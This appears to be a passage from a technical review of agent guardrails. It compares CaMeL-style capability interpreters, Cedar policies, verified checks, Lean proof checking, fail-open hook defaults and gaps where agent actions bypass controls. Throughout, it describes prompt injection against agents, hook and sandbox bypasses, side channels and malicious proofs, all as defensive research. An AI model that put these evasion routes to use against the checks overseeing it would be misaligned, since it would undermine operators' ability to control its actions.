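| Capsicum | The operating system's kernel | The whole kernel, and the code that opens files before capability mode begins |
| seL4 | A small kernel | The hardware, the assumptions of the proof, and whoever distributes the capabilities |
| CHERI | The processor | The processor, and the system software that creates the first capabilities |
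| Hardened JavaScript | The language, with frozen shared objects | The JavaScript engine, the SES library, and every object the host passes in |

### How CaMeL runs a plan written by a model

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, is a defence for agents rather than a checker, but it deals with much the same problem as GuardAgent. In both, a model writes a program that untrusted text must not shape. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, wrote that he had seen alarmingly little progress on prompt injection before CaMeL, which builds on a design he proposed in 2023.

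*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works. A privileged model sees the user's request, which CaMeL trusts, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model extracts information from untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL's own interpreter runs the plan, calls the tools and stores the results in variables, without showing them to the privileged model.

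In one example, the plan reads the messages in a chat channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them, and sends Bob a message about a meeting. A hostile post can't add a step, because the privileged model has already written the plan. But the post could still lead the quarantined model to return a stranger's address instead of Bob's.

To deal with that, the interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people allowed to read it. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a Python function that receives the name of the tool, the arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny". Nikolaou and colleagues' own extension of CaMeL uses a simplified ranking of sources:

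```
trusted < user < untrusted < quarantined model
label(result) = the highest label among the values it came from
```

The text of the meeting message is part of the plan, so it counts as trusted. The address came from the quarantined model, so it has the highest label. A policy that requires a trusted recipient would block the message to the stranger, but it would also block a message to Bob's real address.

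CaMeL's developers call these labels capabilities, but a capability in Hardy's sense gives its holder the right to use a file. A CaMeL label describes a value, and a separate policy determines what the agent may do with it.

The labels would suit the hospital's rule well. The interpreter could mark everything from the diagnosis database as readable only by physicians, and a policy could then prevent the tool that displays answers from showing that data to a nurse. The hospital would write that policy once, so no model would have to write a check for each question.

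However, *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out that CaMeL assumes the user's first message is benign. That assumption doesn't fit the hospital, where the check exists because the user may ask for something forbidden. The policies would still apply to a plan written for a hostile nurse, but the interpreter would be running code that an attacker had influenced.

### What CaMeL costs

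Tallam and Miller cite an early result in which CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark also used to test Sapien and Progent. Later results vary widely with the model. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reprints CaMeL's own results for two models. With OpenAI's o4-mini, CaMeL completed between 62.5% and 81.4% of tasks in each of the four areas, and one attack in 963 succeeded. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, no attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 1.4% of the travel tasks, compared with 74.3% with o4-mini. CaMeL was about equally secure with both models, but its usefulness depended heavily on how well the model could write plans.

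*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) tested CaMeL with four newer models, from 2026, on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks. CaMeL completed 13 to 17 of the tasks without policies, depending on the model, but only four to six with them. With the policies switched off, all four models resisted every attack in the benchmark, so this test can't show how much security the policies added.

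Planning in advance can itself reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran CaMeL without policies on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which one agent delegates work to four others. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The loss seems to be smaller with stronger models, but 13 points is still a lot for a business to accept. Developers also had to add a description of each tool's output format, because the privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of it.

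The drawbacks of a capability system should be smaller for a short safety check, such as a comparison of two lists, because the input and output are known and the check doesn't need to react to surprises. Agents that control a computer's screen are at the other extreme. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that plans for AgentDojo averaged about five tool calls and 52 lines of code, while an improved version of CaMeL for computer use needed 41 calls and 213 lines. The number of branches, points where the plan chooses what to do next, rose from about four to 40. Hostile data can't add a branch, but it can influence the choice made at an existing one, so a plan with more branches gives an attacker more choices to influence.

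### When one agent's data becomes another's instructions

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that several agents can each run CaMeL correctly and still be insecure as a group. In their test, one agent correctly kept untrusted text in a variable but then included it in a message to a second agent. The text's untrusted label did not carry over, so the second agent treated the whole message as a trusted request from its user.

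Across five models, attacks on a version of AgentDojo with several agents succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent. Every remaining success had this cause. The researchers then changed the interpreter so that messages between agents have one part for instructions and another for data, and nothing from a tool can enter the instructions. No attack succeeded after that. On AssetOpsBench, the change reduced the share of tasks completed by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

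If a watched agent runs CaMeL but passes its log to GuardAgent as plain text, GuardAgent's model reads untrusted text without its labels and then writes code. Protecting the agent also protects the checker only if the log keeps its labels and the model that writes the code never sees the untrusted parts.

A different weakness is that CaMeL applies a policy only when the plan reaches the relevant tool. Suppose an agent may disconnect a computer from the network only with a manager's approval. If the plan leaves out the approval, CaMeL may do a long investigation before stopping at the last step. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, turns the plan into a map of its possible paths and checks them before running anything. If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model receives a description of that path and tries to repair the plan. CaMeLoT simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects safe plans.

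### Letting the compiler check

Odersky and colleagues move the enforcement into the compiler. In most programming languages, a type describes what kind of data a function takes and returns. An experimental feature of the language Scala also records which capabilities the function can use. The nurse's check could have this type:

```
check: (Role, List[DatabaseName], PermissionTable) -> Verdict
```

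The plain arrow means the function holds no capabilities. If a model wrote a version that opened a file, the compiler would give it a different type and reject it before it ran. The compiler also has to forbid features that would let code bypass the type checks, including reflection, which caused serious problems in Python and JavaScript.

The researchers' system, TACIT, wraps secret data in a container that accepts only functions without capabilities. An agent can count the words in a secret contract, for example, but the count also stays in the container. This prevents a leak that a microVM would not stop. An agent may need permission to read a private file and to contact an outside model, and it could then send the file's contents to that model without any further permission.

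To test TACIT, the researchers gave an agent a software project with a folder of secrets. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of ten prompt injections and added 11 requests in which the user asked for the secrets directly or under a pretext. With the container, no secret appeared in the agent's output in any of the 131 trials for either model. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets twice and MiniMax M2.5 leaked them 11 times. The attacks mostly tried to persuade the agent to reveal something, so the results are weaker evidence about whether an expert could find a security flaw in the compiler.

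Writing Scala did little harm to the agents' performance. Compared with ordinary tool calls, three models did slightly better on simulated customer service, and one did slightly worse on software repairs, resolving 41.7% of problems instead of 43.3%. On AgentDojo, o4-mini completed 52.9% of the office tasks with TACIT and 81.4% with CaMeL, while Gemini did far better on travel with TACIT than with CaMeL. Odersky and colleagues describe the two systems' usefulness on AgentDojo as comparable, which is generous to TACIT in o4-mini's case.

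TACIT would need a change before the hospital could use it. It hides secrets from the agent's model but shows them to the human user on a separate channel. In the hospital, that user is the nurse, who may not be allowed to see the data.

Zhou and colleagues built a similar system, ELBA, in the language Haskell. To read a file, a program needs a path object, which it can obtain only by narrowing a path it already holds. Code that passes an ordinary string containing a file name instead won't compile. This is Hardy's solution in a modern language. ELBA can also restrict where data comes from. In one test, an agent writing bibliographies could include only entries fetched from a publications database. None of its 925 citations had a wrong author, year or identifier, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent with web search.

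Because the newer models had resisted all of AgentDojo's attacks, Zhou and colleagues made the part of the agent that read a hostile message obey it. Up to 42% of attacks then succeeded without policies, and none of 735 succeeded with them. This test is much better evidence for the policies than the ordinary benchmark, because it doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. The policies still blocked much legitimate work. With no attack, ELBA completed eight to ten of the 21 Slack tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL. The two systems used different policies, so ELBA's design may not account for the whole difference.

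### Where the protection runs out

A capability system enforces the permissions an operator grants, even if they are too broad. If an operator gives the nurse's check a capability for the folder containing all the patient records, hostile code can read them without breaking any rule. TACIT lets an operator approve outside programs for the agent to run, but the compiler can't check what those programs do, so Odersky and colleagues recommend adding a sandbox. Tallam and Miller expect CaMeL's policies to become inconsistent in a company with hundreds of tools, where each tool's policy is a separate Python function. That seems likely, since somebody has to keep all those functions correct.

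Existing libraries cause another problem because they were written to rely on ambient authority. Endo's GitHub page, which covers tools for Hardened JavaScript, notes that most JavaScript libraries get powerful functions, such as the function for making web requests, from global objects. A related tool called LavaMoat drafts a policy based on what each library seems to need, and a person then reviews it. The review matters because a library that already contains hostile code may also appear to need network access. A check that compares two lists can avoid this problem by using no libraries.

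The software that enforces the rules can have bugs too. Wasmtime's capability rules were sound, but flaws in the code enforcing them let modules alter read-only files. If CaMeL's interpreter lost a label, a policy could treat hostile data as trusted. TACIT relies on the Scala compiler and on library code that programmers have marked as safe. Researchers have proved important properties of the underlying type system, but Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to prove that the restricted language for agents provides its intended guarantees.

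Side channels can leak information without breaking any of the rules. Tallam and Miller describe a program that makes a harmless web request a secret number of times, so that anyone who can read the server's log learns the number. Errors and running time can reveal information in the same way. Odersky and colleagues exclude timing from what TACIT protects against. A nurse's check with no network has far fewer ways to signal, but the checker could still record how long it took. Releasing every verdict after the same fixed time would remove most of that signal but add some delay.

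Few people use these systems routinely. npm's page lists Agoric and MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet, as users of Hardened JavaScript. The CloudABI project, which built a portable environment on Capsicum's model, ended for lack of interest, according to Wikipedia's *Capsicum (Unix)*. Hardy warned that adding capabilities to a conventional system sometimes combined the disadvantages of both, and few organisations will replace their operating system just for a safety check.

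Operators may not need Scala, CHERI or a new kernel to use capabilities. WASI, which replaced CloudABI, also uses them, and a WebAssembly module with no host functions already follows Hardy's rule. An operator can run the nurse's check in such a module today.

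## Can a check be written in a language too limited to do harm?

A capability system limits which files a check can reach. An operator can also have the model write its check as a rule in a language that can't open files. A fixed program, called the engine, reads the rule and decides whether to allow a request. Since the model's text never runs as a general-purpose program, a hostile rule can cause a wrong verdict but can't collect the checker's passwords.

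Cedar, Amazon Web Services' open-source language for access rules, is limited in this way. According to its security page, a rule can't read files or contact the network, can't affect how the engine evaluates other rules, and always finishes running.

### The nurse's rule in Cedar

The nurse in GuardAgent's hospital test may read the medication database but not the diagnosis database. In Cedar, the hospital could write:

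```
permit (
    principal in Role::"nurse",
    action == Action::"read",
    resource == Database::"medication"
);
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, and the resource is what they want to use. If the nurse's question needs both databases, the hospital's software sends the engine a separate request for each. The rule permits the first request, but no rule permits the second, so the engine denies it. The hospital can also write `forbid` rules, such as one for suspended accounts, and any `forbid` rule that applies overrides every `permit` rule.

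The engine decides without opening either database. An attacker who influenced the model might get it to write a rule that lets nurses read diagnoses, but the rule couldn't copy the records anywhere. A reviewer would also have a good chance of noticing the mistake, because the rule is only a few lines long.

Cedar's developers still advise caution with rules from strangers. They recommend a length limit, because a very long rule can use up memory or time. Cedar also skips any rule that fails during evaluation, for example because it refers to a detail that the request doesn't include. Skipping a `permit` rule can only block a request, but skipping a `forbid` rule may let a forbidden request through. Cedar's validator can prevent this by comparing the rules with a schema, which describes the users, resources and actions they may mention.

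### How far can an operator trust the engine?

The engine has to be correct, but it is much smaller than the Python interpreter that Stinner would have had to review. In 2024, the code that evaluates Cedar rules and makes the decision was 4,877 lines of Rust, and the parser, which reads the text of a rule, was another 4,114.

In *How We Built Cedar*, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) explain that they wrote the main parts of the engine twice. One version is a short, readable model in Lean, a language for programs and proofs. The other is the much longer Rust version that customers use, which adds optimisations and more helpful error messages. They proved in Lean, for example, that a `forbid` rule always overrides a `permit` and that Cedar's functions always finish. Every day, a testing program generates millions of random inputs and checks whether the two versions agree on them.

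The proofs apply to the Lean version, and only testing connects it to the Rust version. Work on the proofs found four bugs, one of which could have made the validator run forever, and testing found 21 more. The Rust version usually took about 10 microseconds to reach a decision.

The software around the engine has had flaws as well. OSV's *CVE-2026-55773* (2026) describes a problem in CedarJava, which lets Java programs use Cedar. If an application used a particular function to build rules from users' text, a user could change a rule's meaning. OSV's *CVE-2026-55772* (2026) describes a mix-up between two kinds of data passed from Java to the Rust engine. Both flaws have a severity of 8.8, and CedarJava's developers fixed them in the same releases. GitLab (2026) lists a flaw in a tool that connects Cedar to websites. The tool and the web framework read the same address differently, so Cedar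 could check one action while the website carried out another.

A separate version of Cedar, written in Go, applied time-zone offsets in the wrong direction, so a rule that depended on the time could give the wrong answer (Aikido, 2026). As described, these flaws lead to wrong decisions but, unlike the holes in vm2, don't let a rule run commands on the host. The two CedarJava flaws still have high severity scores, because a wrong decision about access can expose everything the rule was meant to protect.

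### How many rules fit?

Many rules that people give to AI agents are too vague to write in any programming language. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks that test whether agents behave safely. Of these, 61% gave the agent no safety rules, and another 24% gave only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without explaining what that meant.

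The researchers then took three agents with more specific rules and decided whether ordinary code could enforce each rule. They left out sentences that only gave information or that the agent could not act on.

| Agent | Benchmark | Rules considered | Enforceable by code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline customer service | τ²-Bench | 51 | 42 |
| Voice assistant in a car | CAR-bench | 18 | 17 |
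| Medical records assistant | MedAgentBench | 57 | 34 |

Code could enforce 93 of the 126 rules, or 74%, and simple checks were enough for all but five of those. Cedar alone could enforce fewer, because the 93 include rules enforced by safeguards such as confirmation prompts and fixed messages to the user. The safeguard most like a Cedar rule examines a tool call before it runs, for instance to confirm that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. According to the study's percentages, such checks could handle 61 of the 126 rules, just under half, without any other safeguard. Cedar could probably help with some of the others if the surrounding software supplied the right information.

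The medical figure is the least certain of the three. That benchmark came without a safety policy, so Hong and colleagues had language models write one, and a real hospital's rules might be quite different.

Most of the rules that code couldn't enforce were about how the agent talks or thinks, such as staying neutral, not making things up, collecting information in a certain order, or using common sense. One airline rule forbids the agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and somebody has to judge what counts as asking. Code could block the compensation tool until the customer types the exact word "compensation", but that would frustrate a customer who wrote "I want my money back". For rules like this, the researchers accept that a model may have to be the judge.

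Code was worth using for the rules it could enforce. Hong and colleagues wrote safeguards by hand and ran the agents with and without them. Without them, agents broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% to 78% of runs, even though their instructions included the rules. The safeguards reduced this to zero by design, since they reject every call that breaks one of these rules. Agents also completed at least as many tasks with the safeguards. GPT-5's success rate rose from 59% to 72% on the car tasks and from 68% to 70% on the airline tasks, though the second increase could easily be due to chance. The researchers think the safeguards helped because a blocked agent receives an error message that explains the problem and can try something else.

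### Having a model write the rules

Hong and colleagues' results are for code that people wrote. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) have a model write Cedar rules instead. An ordinary program first turns the descriptions of the agent's tools into a schema. Gemini 3 Pro then reads the agent's instructions, the tool descriptions and the operator's policy documents, and drafts the rules.

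Cedar's own tools then look for syntax errors, names that aren't in the schema, and rules that conflict or have no effect. If they find a problem, the model can try again up to three times. Next, Gemini 2.5 Flash checks whether the rules match the original English. As in Conseca, this all happens before the agent reads any web pages.

Cedar's tools would catch a rule about a database that doesn't exist, but not a rule that wrongly lets nurses read diagnoses, because that rule is valid Cedar. Only the reviewing model compares the meaning of the rules with the policy, and it can make mistakes too. Hong and colleagues say that GuardAgent can't guarantee safety because a model writes its code. The same objection applies here, since the engine will apply a rule exactly even if the rule is wrong.

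Mondl and colleagues tested the system on the medical policy from Hong and colleagues' study, which has 88 rules before any exclusions. They report that the generated Cedar covers more of the policy than the 23 rules Hong and colleagues had coded by hand, but they don't give an exact share. In the tests, 29 of the Cedar rules blocked something. Fifteen came from the policy document, and the other 14 came from limits that Claude Opus 4.7 had copied from Hong and colleagues' program, so those 14 provide little evidence of how well a model translates English policies.

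The researchers replayed recordings of agents at work and counted how many runs Cedar would have blocked. Even on ordinary tasks, where nobody was trying to break a rule, it would have blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record. Mondl and colleagues count these blocks as violations that the handwritten safeguards had missed. This may be partly right, because the two rules triggered most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before changing anything, and an agent could easily have skipped those steps.

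A checker that blocks almost every change isn't much use to a hospital, and the rules may have been too strict. A recorded agent also can't read the refusal, ask for confirmation and try again, as agents could in Hong and colleagues' live tests. Mondl and colleagues didn't measure how many tasks an agent could still finish under their rules, but they warn that developers tend to switch off protections that get in the way too often.

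Another limitation is that Cedar evaluates each request without a record of earlier ones. A rule that an agent must check a patient's allergies before ordering a drug works only if other software records the check and passes that record to Cedar. The lack of a record also matters when an agent can divide a forbidden action into steps that look harmless. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a different system against such attacks. That system translates each proposed action into logical conditions, which an SMT solver checks against fixed safety rules. No attack succeeded in the two scenarios tested, and the solver's calculation took 0.44 milliseconds on average. The guarantee holds only if the agent can't bypass or tamper with the checker and the logical conditions describe the action correctly.

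### Proving a check before it runs

Cedar can't express some checks, such as those that loop through a long series of test results. *VeriGuard*, a system from Google researchers, uses Python for the check but tries to prove the code correct before using it.

A model first uses the operator's request to write a policy function and a set of conditions that the function has to meet. The policy function is the Python code that will allow or deny each action. VeriGuard then looks for ambiguities in the request and asks the operator about them. If nobody is available to answer, a model chooses the most plausible interpretation.

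Next, a model writes test cases, and VeriGuard runs the function on them and has the model fix any failures. Only then does it try to prove that the function meets its conditions, using a tool called Nagini, which analyses Python code without running it. The goal is a statement of this form:

```
{ C_pre }  p  { C_post }
```

Here `p` is the policy function, `C_pre` is what must be true before it runs, and `C_post` is what must be true afterwards. For the nurse, `C_pre` could state that the user's role is "nurse". `C_post` could state that if the answer is "allow", every requested database is on the nurse's list. A successful proof covers every input that satisfies `C_pre`, including combinations of databases that nobody thought to test. If the proof fails, the model uses the error to revise the code or the conditions, and VeriGuard tries the proof again, up to a fixed number of times.

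The proof shows that the function meets the stated conditions, but not that the conditions express what the hospital wanted. If the model had put diagnosis on the nurse's list when it wrote the conditions, Nagini could correctly prove that a function granting access met them. The researchers acknowledge that the model can get the conditions wrong, so the value of the proof depends on a person checking them.

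The proof also doesn't cover whether the function's arguments are correct. When the agent acts, another model reads the agent's data and fills in those arguments, such as the list of databases. If that model omits the diagnosis database, the function will give the correct answer for an incomplete list.

A condition about the verdict also does not rule out other effects, so the operator would have to forbid file and network access separately or keep the function in a sandbox. The testing stage needs a sandbox anyway, because it runs the model's code before Nagini has proved anything about it.

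VeriGuard classified every case in GuardAgent's hospital test correctly with all three models the researchers tried, slightly better than GuardAgent did. This suggests that one carefully prepared function can replace writing a new program for every question. On GuardAgent's web test, VeriGuard with GPT-4o caught 99 of the 100 violations but blocked about nine permitted actions, for an accuracy of 95.1%. AGrail did better on that test with the same model.

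The researchers also used Agent Security Bench, a set of attacks on agents in areas such as finance and commerce. No attack succeeded against VeriGuard or against a plain language model that judged each action from the same information. But agents finished more of their work under VeriGuard. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, they completed 63.3% of tasks, compared with 40.2% under the plain model. Some of that advantage may come from how VeriGuard intervenes. In the 63.3% result, it stopped just the suspicious tool call and told the agent which rule it had broken. When it blocked the whole action instead, agents completed 38.1% of tasks.

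These results provide little evidence that the proof itself helps. The researchers added VeriGuard's stages one at a time, and the attack rate had fallen to zero before they added the proof. A proof is most useful for rare cases that tests miss, and a benchmark may not contain any. Cedar's history is better evidence, since Disselkoen and colleagues think the bug that could make their validator run forever would have been hard to find by testing.

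### Why Lean checks a proof again

A model may submit a program with a proof that the program is safe. If the proof is in Lean, checking it can involve running code the model wrote, because a Lean proof can contain small programs, called tactics, that construct parts of the proof when it is built. Lean's documentation warns that tactics can do anything when they run, and that a malicious proof can take over the machine, after which further checks on that machine are of little use. The documentation puts AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed in the same category as malicious ones.

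Lean's developers therefore separate building a proof from deciding whether it is valid. Their tool, Comparator, was first used in competitions where language models submit proofs. The operator writes the statement to be proved in a trusted file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports it as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it confirms that the proof is about the operator's statement and uses only the assumptions the operator allowed. It then passes the data to Lean's kernel, which checks each logical step. Tactics can run any code inside the sandbox, but the verdict depends only on the exported data.

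Lean's *Comparator* page lists what the operator still has to trust, including the sandbox, the kernel and the statement in the trusted file. The sandbox lets the submitted code read the machine's entire filesystem, so it protects the verdict better than it protects secrets. An operator should run Comparator on a machine that holds no keys or customer data.

The page also warns about challenges that leave a definition for the submitter to fill in. The submitter can sometimes choose a definition that makes the proof trivial, so somebody has to check those answers separately. A model that writes VeriGuard's conditions could likewise write ones that make the proof trivial.

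Several flaws in 2026 tested this arrangement. On 22 July, Lean (2026) fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The flaw let malicious code make the kernel accept a false proof, but only if the code ran in the same process as the kernel. Comparator runs the two in separate processes, so the flaw didn't affect it.

Six days later, Lean (2026) fixed a flaw that did work through Comparator. With help from AI, Ramana Kumar had used it to publish a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. According to the Lean team's own account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, the team pushed a fix an hour after receiving a bug report.

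Comparator can also run a proof through nanoda, an independently written kernel. The idea is that two separate programs are unlikely to make the same mistake. Nanoda did not have the flaw that Kumar used, but Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both that flaw and an unrelated one in nanoda. In August, Lean (2026) fixed two more kernel flaws. An OpenAI researcher had found one of them with the company's internal models, and nanoda caught the false proofs based on it. But nanoda accepted a false proof based on the other. A second kernel is therefore a useful safeguard, but it can fail too.

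The next example was a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that the kernel was working properly. Lean's compiled code and its logical definitions gave different answers for the same operation on text, and the proof assumed that the compiled code was correct. That assumption appears in the list that Lean can print for any proof, so Comparator would have rejected the proof unless the operator had allowed the assumption.

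Cedar's developers write their own proofs, so malicious ones are a minor concern for them. Malicious proofs are a bigger concern when a guardrail accepts Lean code from a model, as in Rashie's proposal for financial agents. Such a guardrail would need at least Comparator's separation, and preferably a second kernel.

VeriGuard could use the same arrangement. An operator could run the tests in a throwaway sandbox, copy out only the function's text, and give that text to Nagini on another machine. The conditions would come from a file a person had written or approved, so the model couldn't make the proof easier by changing them.

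## Can a well-isolated check still return a wrong verdict?

Suppose the hospital runs the check on the nurse's access in a microVM with no network, credentials or shared folders, and the check wrongly returns "allow" for the diagnosis database. The sandbox worked as intended, but the nurse can still see records that the rules forbid. Isolation limits what the code can reach, but the code can return a wrong verdict without reaching anything outside the sandbox.

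A well-isolated check can still return a wrong verdict because the code may misstate the rule, or the text under review may have influenced the code. A stronger sandbox doesn't fix either problem, and it doesn't help if the check crashes or times out, or if the action never reaches the check.

### When the code has the wrong rule

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a list of commands it can run without asking the user. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), a report from Pillar Security, reports that the list included a Git command because its name suggested that it only read data, although it did more with certain options. The check compared names correctly, but it should have tested for what the whole command would do. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid a bounty for it.

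Most checks look for forbidden actions, so they may also miss harm that an agent causes by leaving out a necessary one. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* gives the example of an agent that added a "remember me" option to a backup program's login page. The agent did nothing forbidden, but it never made the server reject expired sessions, so an old login could stay usable for too long.

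In coding tasks where the agent's program worked as requested, 80.8% of the programs written with GLM-5.3 failed their safety tests. A missing step contributed to the failure in 56.9% of all the runs and a forbidden action in 30.0%, with some runs having both. GPT-5.6 Sol assigned these causes, so the exact split is uncertain, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash showed the same pattern.

A check that runs before each action can't report a missing step, because the agent might still take it later. The operator needs another check when the agent finishes, but models are not yet good at finding missing steps. The best of 14 existing models found only 49.0% of them in a set of records that human experts had reviewed. A model trained for this task found 57.5%.

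Some rules require a check to keep a record of earlier requests. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that a fixed checking program can enforce a rule only if it can determine, from what it has stored, whether the history so far is acceptable. For example, a check that keeps no record of past requests can't limit a nurse to 20 patient records a day, however well it is written.

### When the text under review changes the answer

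Hostile text can lead a model to write a faulty check, and text can also cause a check written by a person to return a wrong verdict.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, lets developers add hooks, which are scripts that run at set points, such as before the agent executes a command. In *beforeShellExecution hook*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user described a hook meant to block Git's `push` command. The script correctly refused the command, but it copied the command into its response in a way that made the response invalid. Cursor couldn't read the refusal, so it let the command run. The person who replied in the thread agreed that this was the wrong default for a security hook.

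### When the check gives no answer

What happens after a crash or a timeout depends on whether the checker fails open or fails closed. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and 2% of the checks fail to run:

```
10,000 × 0.02 = 200
```

If the checker fails open, 200 actions a day go ahead unchecked. If it fails closed, it blocks 200 actions a day.

Suppose 1% of the actions are forbidden and checks fail at random, so two of the 200 actions would be forbidden. Failing open lets both through, while failing closed stops them along with 198 harmless ones. If the working checks miss 5% of violations, they already let through about five a day, so failing open raises the total to about seven.

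On these numbers, failing open looks reasonable, but only if the failures are random. If a misbehaving agent or an outsider can make a check crash or run slowly, many more of the day's 100 forbidden actions could go unchecked. Retrying each failed check would reduce the 200 failures to four if the second attempt also failed 2% of the time, but it won't help when an input crashes the check every time.

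Most of the products below fail open by default. The table draws on documentation from Anthropic and GitHub, Cursor's *Hooks*, Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its Guardrails library, and Mend's *Error handling*. Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, has HTTP hooks that send the details of an action to a web address for a decision.

| Product | Default when a check fails to run | What the operator can do |
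| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code hooks | On most events, the action proceeds | Set `onFailure` to `"block"` on command and HTTP hooks |
| Copilot command hooks, before a tool call | A crash blocks the call, but a timeout doesn't | Keep checks well within the time limit |
| Copilot HTTP hooks, before a tool call | The call proceeds | Use a command hook, which blocks on a crash |
| Cursor hooks | The action proceeds | Set `failClosed` to `true` |
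| Azure OpenAI content filter | The request completes without filtering | Look for an error in the filter results |
| OpenAI Guardrails | The request continues, with no violation reported | Set `raise_guardrail_errors` to `True` |
| Mend guardrails | The request continues, with `execution_failed` set | Look for that field in the result |

OpenAI's default lets unchecked text through, so its name, "Fail-Safe Mode", is misleading. Microsoft and Mend at least record that the check didn't run, but an application has to look for that record.

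If a hook fails and lets an action through in Claude Code or Copilot, the normal permission rules still apply, so the user may have to approve the action. Copilot's cloud agent has all its tool permissions granted in advance and no user to ask, so if a hook times out, there is little else to stop the call.

Unix programs usually signal an error with exit code 1, but a Claude Code hook that exits with code 1 and returns no valid decision lets the action proceed by default. Only exit code 2 reliably blocks it. Anthropic warns developers about this and recommends the permission system instead of a hook for rules that must always hold.

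Timeouts are a particular problem for checks that use a language model. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measured the delay that guardrails added to each safe task. AgentSpec, which only matches rules, added almost none, and classifiers that call one small model added 0.12 to 0.60 seconds. RoboSafe, which reasons about every action, added 22.81 seconds. On the hospital test with GPT-4, GuardAgent's average time was well over the 30-second default limit for a Copilot hook. If an operator used it as a Copilot hook without raising the limit, many tool calls would probably go ahead before their checks had finished.

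Setting a hook to fail closed isn't enough if its script allows commands when it hits an error. In *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*, another thread on Cursor's forum, a developer's hook blocked a command in a manual test but not in real use. On Windows, Cursor put an invisible character at the start of the data it sent to the hook, so the script couldn't read the data and its error handling returned "allow". Cursor treated this as a valid answer, so the `failClosed` setting didn't take effect.

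Failing closed also causes problems. According to the May 2026 bug report *Hooks no longer accept null and failed closed*, a Cursor update began blocking actions whenever a hook returned an empty answer, which earlier versions had accepted. Developers whose hooks had worked for months could find their agents stuck. *Design Decisions*, the documentation for one set of security hooks, defends failing open because infrastructure problems should not stop a developer's work. That is reasonable when the check is one of several protections and the action is easy to undo, but it doesn't justify letting an agent delete a database.

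One policy may not suit every action, since a robot that can't get permission to stop may hurt somebody. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) proposes a checker for robots controlled by language models. It rejects ordinary actions whenever the policy checker fails, but operators can authorise a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping or calling for human help, under their own narrow rules. A hospital could similarly let a doctor look up a patient's allergies during an outage while blocking changes to the record.

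### When the action never reaches the check

A check can judge only the actions it receives. A company might put a gateway between its agent and the agent's tools and check every request that passes through. But if the agent can also start a program on its own machine, that program can open a network connection that bypasses the gateway.

*guardscope* measures how much a control misses in this way. It lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, including calls to remote tools, new programs, direct network connections and scheduled jobs. It also identifies eight arrangements, one with no control and seven with controls in different positions, from a gateway in front of the agent to the operating system's kernel.

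The method has two stages. The first examines a control's source code to predict which paths it can check. In the second, real agent software performs a fixed set of 15 actions without a language model, so every run is the same. A separate sensor in the kernel records what happened on the machine. The researchers then compare the sensor's record with the control's own log and classify each action as checked, bypassed, or prevented by something else, such as a network block.

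They ran all eight arrangements with the agent program Pi and repeated one arrangement with a second agent program, OpenClaw. The controls included Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, the open-source agentgateway, and ActPlane, which works in the kernel.

| Arrangement | Checked | Not checked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pi's own permission system plus Microsoft's gateway | 7 tool calls | 8 actions, including file writes, new programs and direct network connections |
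| ActPlane in the kernel | 7 actions, of which it allowed 6 and denied 1 | 7 tool calls and 1 network message |

The two arrangements miss mostly different actions. Going by these counts, together they would have checked 14 of the 15. The researchers also recommend combining controls at different layers, because a kernel control has access to file names and network addresses but not to which tool the agent meant to use. Adding more controls above the kernel would help less, because in the researchers' analysis five of the 15 paths bypass every position there, including those taken by programs that keep running in the background after the agent's request has finished.

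The researchers chose the 15 actions, and a real agent might make far more tool calls than direct connections, so the counts don't show that a typical gateway misses half of what an agent does. The actions exercised only four of the 15 paths, and the results for the other 11 come from analysis. The researchers add that "checked" means only that an action went through a control, which might still have made the wrong decision.

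Product settings can create gaps too. Cursor documents that its cloud agents sometimes start in a read-only environment where hooks don't run. The agent can't change files there, but a hook meant to stop it from reading a secret wouldn't be active yet. Cloud agents also skip hooks that use a model to judge an action, so a developer who tested such a hook on a laptop would lose its protection by moving the work to the cloud.

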